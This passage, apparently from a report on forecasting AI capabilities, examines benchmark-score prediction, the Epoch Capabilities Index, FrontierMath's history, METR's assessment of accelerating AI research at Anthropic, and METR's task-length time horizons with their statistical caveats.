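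The 39% success rate is therefore specific to one collection of tasks and models. But it is a better guide than the Apple errors for someone who picks a new task and can test only small models. Errors of about two points are realistic for an established benchmark on which scores have already begun to rise.

### Using more than the average loss

Two teams have tried to recover some of the information that averaging the loss throws away. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores, using 144 public training runs and 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. It predicts the scores for the rest of the run.

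Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic laws, the S-shaped curves of the two-stage method. The researchers had given the logistic laws the true later loss instead of a forecast, so all of their error came from converting loss to score. The logistic laws' errors were about four times as large on model families unlike those in the fit as on familiar ones.

The network had an advantage because it received the new run's early scores and the logistic laws did not. A version with early scores but no loss data beat the logistic laws on nine of the ten benchmarks for which the paper lists results. Averaged over those ten, the errors were 3.6 points for the logistic laws, 2.1 for this version and 1.8 for the full network, so most of the gain came without loss data. The method could help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it can't forecast the scores of a model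 whose training hasn't started.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions written by stronger models. At each token they recorded, for example, whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses, and how uncertain the model was. They combined such measurements into 80 candidate predictors, or proxy metrics. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has read the beginning of a solution. This could give a forecaster some warning while the test score is still at chance.

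The proxies were much better than loss at ranking 18 models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Their rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. To test forecasting over time, the team used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, which took about 18 times as much compute. The average error across ten benchmarks was 2.4 points for forecasts based on the proxies, 5.9 for those based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute.

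The results behind that average varied widely. The proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exact. The ten benchmarks were also fairly easy multiple-choice tests. On the hard reasoning tests, Patel and colleagues showed that they could extrapolate the proxies during training, but they did not forecast the scores.

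### When equal loss means equal ability

Under some conditions, average loss does seem to be enough to predict benchmark scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) reports results for models with 14 to 600 million parameters, trained on text from a single collection. Some trained only on fresh text, some on repeated text, and others also on paraphrases. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss, all the runs fell on one curve. Models this small get almost nothing right on harder tests such as GSM8K, so for those tests the researchers instead measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answer. Those results also fell on one curve, though predicting an answer's text is easier than solving the problem.

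In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues report similar evidence for model design. They compared two positions for the normalisation layer and found that models with equal loss had similar scores on several simple tasks. They also cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), in which this match held when scale, architecture and even tokenisation changed, as long as the training data stayed the same. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) adds a fairly strict test, because its researchers chose their training methods by loss alone and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project. Scores on three benchmarks then followed much the same pattern as loss.

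The counterexamples mostly change something that these studies held fixed. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares two series of models trained for the study with the same architecture but very different data. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on several tests. The paper also reports public models with equal loss on the same validation text but different scores.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that had the same size and training set-up but different weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights from growing too large. Two versions of a billion-parameter model finished pretraining with losses of 2.609 and 2.706. After fine-tuning (further training on examples) for reasoning tasks, the version with the worse loss, 2.706, did noticeably better. The researchers saw such reversals in three of their five groups of models. So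 pretraining loss doesn't measure how much a model will gain from later training.

Equal loss is a good sign of equal ability when the models learned from the same data, the researchers measured loss on the same text, and the benchmark scores come from before any further training. Most of the evidence comes from small models and simple tests. A developer's next commercial model will usually break at least one of these conditions, since developers change their data between models and add more RL. Even when all three hold, the rule applies only to models with the same loss, so it doesn't give the score at a loss that no model has yet reached.

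### What to ask of a predicted score

The metric is the first thing to check in a forecast of benchmark scores, because the same model can score much higher when a test gives partial credit than when it counts only fully solved tasks. On *APEX-Accounting*, for example, the best model in July met more than half of the grading criteria, but no model solved even a quarter of the tasks. A forecast that the share of criteria met will reach 80% is therefore little help in predicting how many month-end closes a model will complete correctly.

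It also matters which tasks the forecast covers and who chose them. An average over many benchmarks is easier to predict than any one of them, and a forecaster who drops tasks whose scores scale irregularly will report smaller errors. If current models still score at chance on a task, there is no trend to extend, and the forecast needs other evidence, such as proxy metrics that are already improving.

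A forecast should give the predicted model's compute as a multiple of that used for the fitted models. Evidence supports the direct law up to 6.7 times the compute, and the proxy metrics up to 18 times within a single training run. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast reached 1,000 times, but for one kind of task and with a metric suited to forecasting. These figures don't apply to a model whose developer has changed the data or added a new stage of training.

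Finally, it matters whether the forecaster published the number before training began. Krajewski, Hu and Patel, each with colleagues, tested their methods on results they had kept out of the fit. Such backtests expose a formula that fits only old data, but researchers can still choose the formula or the benchmarks after seeing the results. Registering a forecast in advance prevents this, and including a range makes the forecast more useful. Hu and colleagues gave ranges that should have contained 80% of the later scores, and 77.6% fell inside them.

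## Benchmark trends across released models

Outsiders can't run a developer's small training experiments, but they can test each model once it is released and extrapolate the trend in scores. Successive models differ in size, training data, RL and inference budget, so the trend shows how fast scores rose but not which of these differences raised them.

### Why one benchmark makes a poor trend line

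A benchmark can only separate models of roughly the right strength, because weaker models all score near zero and stronger ones all score near the top. Models often pass through the range in between in a year or two. Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to build FrontierMath from original problems that would take specialists hours or days. *FrontierMath*, an encyclopedia article on systems-analysis.ru, reports that all six systems in the original 2024 tests scored below 2%. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89% on the main set, Tiers 1–3. A harder set, Tier 4, was ready in June 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by September 2026 models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI considered the set saturated.

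A benchmark's trend line flattens as scores approach the maximum, whether or not the models are still improving. That maximum may be lower than 100%, because some questions have wrong answers in the key. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, are faulty. In Epoch AI's own runs, all models together had solved 87% of the problems.

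Test questions can also leak into the pretraining text if they and their answers are on the web, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Epoch AI therefore keeps all but twelve of the FrontierMath problems private. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to systems-analysis.ru, had access to all but 50 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them. Epoch AI can check by comparing a model's scores on the two sets, since a model that had seen the other 250 problems should do worse on the 50 it hadn't. This check is fairly imprecise, because if a model can solve 90% of such problems, its score on 50 of them has a standard error of about 4 points.

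A developer can also raise a benchmark score without leaked test questions, by training the model on tasks that resemble the test. The score then rises faster than the model's ability on other tasks.

Finally, test conditions change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a set-up that lets the model run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem, far more than early models could have used. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in November 2025 alone Epoch AI increased the token allowance and began to accept runs in which up to 2% of the attempts had failed for technical reasons. It also found that a public problem contained a wording mistake and that several models had been correctly answering the problem as written.

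### A backtest on FrontierMath

FrontierMath's short history shows how much a forecast can depend on seemingly minor choices. A forecaster trying at the end of 2025 to predict the best score for September 2026 would have seen it rise from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and then to 40.7% by the end of 2025. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, it had reached 94% by September 2026.

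Before fitting anything, the forecaster should check that these scores refer to the same test. They don't:

| Score | Problem set |
|---|---|
| 2% | An early collection (119 problems in the original paper) |
| 24% | 180 problems, in a run by OpenAI, which reported 25.2% |
| 40.7% | The completed first version, with 300 problems |
| 94% | Presumably version 2, with 295 problems, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 |

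A straight line fitted to benchmark scores in percentage points eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often use log odds instead. For a score s, written as a fraction, the log odds are ln(s/(1 − s)). A score of 50% has log odds of 0, and the log odds can rise forever without the score reaching 100%.

On the log-odds scale, 2% is −3.89 and 40.7% is −0.38, a rise of 3.52 in a year. September is about 0.7 of a year later, so the forecaster adds 2.46 and gets 2.08, which converts back to 89%. If the forecaster starts from 24% (−1.15) instead, the rise is only 0.78 in a year, and the forecast is 54%.

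| Starting score, end of 2024 | Log-odds forecast for September 2026 | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 89% | 68% |
| 24% (after o3) | 54% | 52% |

The two starting scores are days or weeks apart, but extrapolating from them on the log-odds scale gives forecasts that differ by 35 points. For the lower starting score, the choice of scale changes the forecast by 21 points.

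The 94% does not by itself show that the first forecast used the right method, because the benchmark changed. Version 2 corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five more, and the corrections raised scores, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. As an extreme case, suppose that no model could have got a mark on any of those 128 problems and that the earlier sets had the same share of faults. A score of 40.7% on the whole set would then be 71% on the sound problems, while 2% and 24% would become 3.5% and 42%. The log-odds forecasts would rise to 98% and 85%, and the straight line from the lower start would pass 100%.

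Models probably still got marks on some of the faulty problems, which would make the real effect smaller. But the correction alone could account for much of the gap between 54% and 94%, so this backtest can't show which method was better. Epoch AI has since tested some older models on version 2, and a forecaster should start from those scores.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Joining many benchmarks together avoids some of these problems, because a harder test can take over when an easier one saturates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who give each model a single ability and each benchmark a single difficulty:

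score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the ability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope. It is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, on which scores rise gradually.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A score of 30% could mean a weak model or a hard benchmark, so the method has to estimate ability and difficulty together. A computer adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models scored on benchmarks from both sets. These comparisons depend on overlap, so the team left out models with scores on three benchmarks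 or fewer. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to zero.

The formula also explains the appeal of log odds. It rearranges to ln(s/(1 − s)) = α_b(C_m − D_b), so the log odds of every benchmark score rise at a steady rate if and only if ability does.

For the public index, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 isn't 15% better than one at 130. One unit of C equals about 24 points.

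The scores are less precise than they look in a ranking. In an Epoch AI table from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but their confidence intervals overlap (151.5 to 158.4 and 149.0 to 157.0). Scores for older models are much less certain. GPT-4's interval is 18 points wide, which is more than a year of progress.

A single number also can't show what a model specialises in. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. To predict bookkeeping performance from an index forecast, a forecaster would need the difficulty and slope of a bookkeeping benchmark, which requires scores from several models on the same version of it. The forecaster would also have to assume that developers don't favour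 or neglect accounting.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability had risen by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points. Extending that trend for three years, to October 2028, adds 1.65 units, or about 39 points, which is roughly three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The interval for the slope gives a range of 32 to 48 points, but this covers only uncertainty about the past rate, not the chance that the rate will change. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

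A line the team fitted to data up to September 2024 gave predictions that were slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models arrived just after the cut-off. The team had deliberately chosen that date as the worst case.

### The change of slope in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the index, using a computer to select the date where they meet, and found that the index rose about 90% faster from April 2024. In the paper by Ho and colleagues, the slope rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Extending the later line for three years gives 49 points instead of 39.

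This alone is weak evidence of an acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which progress was steady, and on average they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time. Their threshold for an acceleration was a doubling of the slope, and the real data fell just short of it. The slope before the break also depends on the older models, whose scores are the least certain.

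A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), is more convincing because it tests how well curves predict later data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series, checked them against the rest, and repeated this with longer early parts. Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests) showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line allows. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

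The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not concentrated on this kind of work, but a change would also have been hard to detect because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy. The speed-up is therefore fairly well established for that kind of task but may not extend to others. Its shape is less clear, because several curves, from gentle bends to steep exponentials, fitted each measure almost as well as the best one. These curves give similar values for next month but very different ones for 2029.

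### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 a second change of slope attracted much more attention. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR staff examine its internal data for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

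| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out this condition when it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

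*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI doing research work, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement deserves weight because its staff saw the data, but outsiders have to rely on it as expert testimony.

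Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tests the claim in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by working out what it implies. Cotra treats progress as the product of training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and AI speeds up only the work, the gain is the square root of the speedup, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times as much work.

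Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent but only weak confirmation. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that if AI had doubled progress at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as strong. It reports that OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of AI coding tools after July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The objection is fair, though a shortage of compute could hold down the number of experiments while their quality improves.

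Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if the pace of progress doubled without faster growth in compute, extra research work can't be almost useless without extra compute. But Davidson adds that compute could still cap future speed-ups at several times today's pace, and a year in which the pace only doubled can't show whether such a cap exists.

### A later arrival of reinforcement learning

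*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, responds to METR's report with an explanation that doesn't require a speed-up from AI researchers. On this reading, the frontier trend broke in 2024 because OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time, began to improve faster. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later, could be the cause in both cases.

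Epoch AI's table supports the part about 2024. Anthropic's best score rose by 11 points in the eleven months from Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 12 points a year) and by 16 in the next fifteen months, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 13 a year). OpenAI's rose by less than 3 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 22 in the fifteen months to GPT-5. The early scores are imprecise, but the contrast is large.

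This reading also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why METR still credited most of the current acceleration to AI after seeing Anthropic's data on RL. Both explanations could be true if RL started the acceleration and AI research is sustaining it.

Part of the rise may have been a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, so *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) suggests that it is about five times larger. A larger model can bring forward progress that would have come later anyway. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards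 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which is evidence against a jump with no change of slope.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. The current trend on Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If a larger model caused much of the rise, the index should gain fewer than 29 points over the next year. If RL caused it, progress could continue at about 29 points a year until the gains from RL run out. If AI research is the main cause, the rate could keep rising, unless compute or harder problems hold it back. OpenAI's next models offer a partial test because the company's gains from RL came earlier. A second clear break in its trend, without faster growth in compute, would favour AI research as the cause.

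## Trends in the length of tasks models complete

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI progress because it expresses a model's ability in hours and minutes of human work, whereas a point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. The time horizon is easy to misread, though, since a horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do a day's work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

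Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script in a list of files, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a program to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading program with specialised chip code takes 8 hours.

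To measure these times, professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock, making more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Where METR had no usable times, its researchers estimated the length.

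Models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. How long the model takes doesn't count. For each model, a computer fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's time horizon.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
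- σ is the same function as in the formula for the ECI.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If β is 1, the formula simplifies to p = h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon then completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

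METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from the models' own scores. METR's approach gives the result a familiar unit, but it assumes that a task's difficulty for models rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

METR has changed its tasks twice since the original paper:

| Reported | Tasks | Longest horizon | Doubling time |
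|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170, of which 14 take people eight hours or more | About 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228, of which 31 take eight hours or more | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024 |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

The second row comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

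Models soon became too capable for the revised task set as well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models harder tasks with checkable answers. The figures in the last row come from these tasks. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

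The estimates of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and 27 hours in November come from different tasks, and the first is very imprecise, so a doubling time calculated from the two is unreliable. It would be about eight months, more than twice METR's figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days). METR's figure is also longer than the 89 days that METR measured in January for models since 2024, possibly also because the tasks changed.

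METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

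Models are weaker at work that can't be checked automatically, possibly because RL is difficult to apply to it. Two tasks are too few to measure how fast the gap is closing, though, and Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

### Extending the trend by a year

If h₀ is today's horizon and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after m months is h₀ × 2^(m/d). From 27 hours in November 2026, the two doubling times that METR has reported most prominently give:

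| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | Horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 270 hours | About 2,700 hours | September 2027 |
| 7 months | About 90 hours | About 290 hours | June 2028 |

The forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and by more than nine after two. An error in the starting point matters less in the long run because its proportional effect stays constant. If the true horizon today were 14 or 54 hours instead of 27, every figure for 12 or 24 months ahead would halve or double. Combining both uncertainties gives a range of about 45 to 540 hours for November 2027.

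The recent rate does better in a backtest. In March 2025 the best horizon was about 50 minutes. Extending it by 20 months with a seven-month doubling time gives 6 hours for November 2026, less than a quarter of what METR found. But there was already some sign that growth had sped up, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a possible doubling time of four months in 2024. That rate gives 27 hours, which is close to what METR found. Neither measurement is precise enough to expect so close a match, especially as the tasks changed in between.

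Cotra's forecast also shows how noisy the measurements are. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend. By March, Cotra thought this looked much too low because of Opus 4.6's result. But November's result, on harder tasks, was 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast.

The recent rate could still be a poor guide to the next year. It includes gains from the spread of reasoning models, which may not recur, and it would probably fall if compute grew more slowly. A forecast should therefore include the slower rate in its range, even if its central estimate uses the faster one.

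### Whether the tasks resemble real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained, comes with full instructions and has a result that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* stresses that no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

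Kwa and colleagues found that success on messier tasks rose about as fast as on tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. Messiness therefore seemed to lower the time horizon without slowing its growth, though they acknowledged that their experiments could detect only large differences in trend.

How long a task takes also depends heavily on how well the person knows the job. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

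Horizons also differ between fields. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reports that models' horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at its screen. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success rate. This is odd if higher-priced jobs take longer and longer jobs are harder, and METR has no explanation for it.

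Dividing the horizon by a constant would account for these differences only if horizons grew equally fast everywhere. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that they don't, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons on this internal work were 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than the METR trend implies. OpenAI's horizons also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026.

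Naam derived part of the METR side of the comparison by converting ECI scores into time horizons. Some of the gap may come from that conversion, and some from internal tasks that were impossible to complete, an objection Naam discusses. The record of internal work also covers only four months at one company. But if growth on internal work stays slower, a forecast that extends METR's trend to ordinary work will overestimate progress by more each year.

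The small number of long tasks is a separate problem. In January's revised set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) names the mix of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When its statistician left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering problems, on which Opus 4.6 did very well.

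### Whether human time measures difficulty

Human completion times measure a task's length only roughly. According to METR's March note, 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, according to the note, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

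Passing more easy tasks can also lower a model's horizon. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could now fall more steeply.

Errors in METR's estimates of human completion times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If METR overstated every human time by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for failed attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in human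 times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, their times would understate how long those tasks take everyone else, and the doubling time could be wrong.

A deeper objection is that even perfect timings of humans might not show how hard tasks are for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures as well as from human time, and allowed the relationship between time and difficulty to be nonlinear.

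Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold rise. On tasks held out of the fit, the new curves predicted success better than a version of METR's method on all twelve measures the statisticians tried.

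The corrections matter mostly for the history of the trend, because the biggest were for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted their own estimates of ability without converting them into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart after rescaling.

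They warn mainly that the data end at about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again for a stretch between 30 and 300 hours, models could cross that stretch with little improvement, but if it rises more steeply there, even rapid improvement would add few hours to the length of tasks they can complete. The forecast of 270 hours assumes that difficulty rises at a steady rate across a range where METR has hardly any measurements.

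### An exponential or an S-curve

Growth that eventually levels off can look exponential at first. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was June 6, 2025. Its squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

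That comparison favours the S-curve unfairly, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, which gives most weight to the latest and longest horizons, whereas METR minimises errors in its logarithm, which gives every model equal weight. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested it on the data they had used to fit it. They offered the S-curve as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast, not a refutation.

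Later models are a better test, and they show that the simple S-curve was wrong. An S-curve of this kind is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates on either side of the inflection date were 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 for Grok 4, from July, which puts the ceiling at roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the fit, reached 289 minutes on the same tasks, though the lower bound of its interval was 110. For Opus 4.6, even the lower bound, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, and the 27 hours for November 2026 is about eight times as high.

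Ge and colleagues' second version is harder to dismiss. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training in reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They proved that the product of several such curves can keep growing until the last one flattens, provided each rises as the previous one levels off. On this view, the trend lasts only as long as developers keep finding new sources of improvement.

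This version put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and began to diverge from METR's forecast in July. METR's November results don't support it, but they come from different tasks and cover only a few months after the forecasts diverge.

Curve fitting is unlikely to settle which path the trend will follow. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), four curve shapes fitted METR's data about equally well. On average, the exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and an accelerating curve reached it in November 2027, while a curve with a ceiling almost never did. METR chose not to fit an S-curve for a similar reason. Until growth visibly slows, small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.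 The exponential is more trustworthy than the early S-curve because it has predicted later models better, though only at horizons of up to about a day.

### What a 27-hour horizon means

The 27-hour figure describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. METR notes that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Its definition also doesn't count a long list of small jobs as a long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

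A 50% success rate can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who doesn't know which group a new task belongs to still has to check the work. In its January note, METR adds that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work a model can take over. The remaining failures may be less frequent but take longer to fix.

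Horizons of months or years are harder still to interpret. People who spend a year on a project normally work with colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but according to METR's January note, none of its tasks involved interacting with a person. It is therefore unclear whether a model with a one-year horizon could replace an employee who gets regular guidance or one who works independently.

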